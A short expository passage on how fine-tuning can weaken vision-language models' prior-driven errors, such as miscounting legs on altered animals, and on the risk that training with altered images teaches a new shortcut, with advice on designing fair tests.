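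There is some evidence that training can weaken a prior without teaching a new skill. Fine-tuning one layer of Llama 3 8B on a few thousand examples corrected most of its prior-driven errors on counting and deciphering. *Seeing Through the Chain* proposes a related method for pictures that uses damaged images and misleading prompts to provoke a model's typical hallucinations, then trains the model to avoid them. Liu and colleagues found that the type of training data mattered more than the amount. MM-R1-7B, with about 6,000 training examples for reasoning, balanced reasoning and perception better than R1-OneVision-7B, which had about 157,000 training examples.

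The main danger of training on altered pictures is that the model learns a new shortcut. Every altered animal in VLMBias has one extra leg, so a model trained on those pictures could score well by recalling the usual number and adding one. It would then miscount the legs on a three-legged dog, and perhaps on ordinary dogs too.

Even a model that learns to count properly may learn a prior that is wrong for ordinary use. If half the dogs in its training data had five legs, it would greatly overestimate how often dogs have extra legs, and a shadow that looks a little like a leg could lead it to answer "five" for a normal dog. A fair test of counterfactual training should therefore use subjects and alterations absent from the training data, and many ordinary pictures, including unclear ones.
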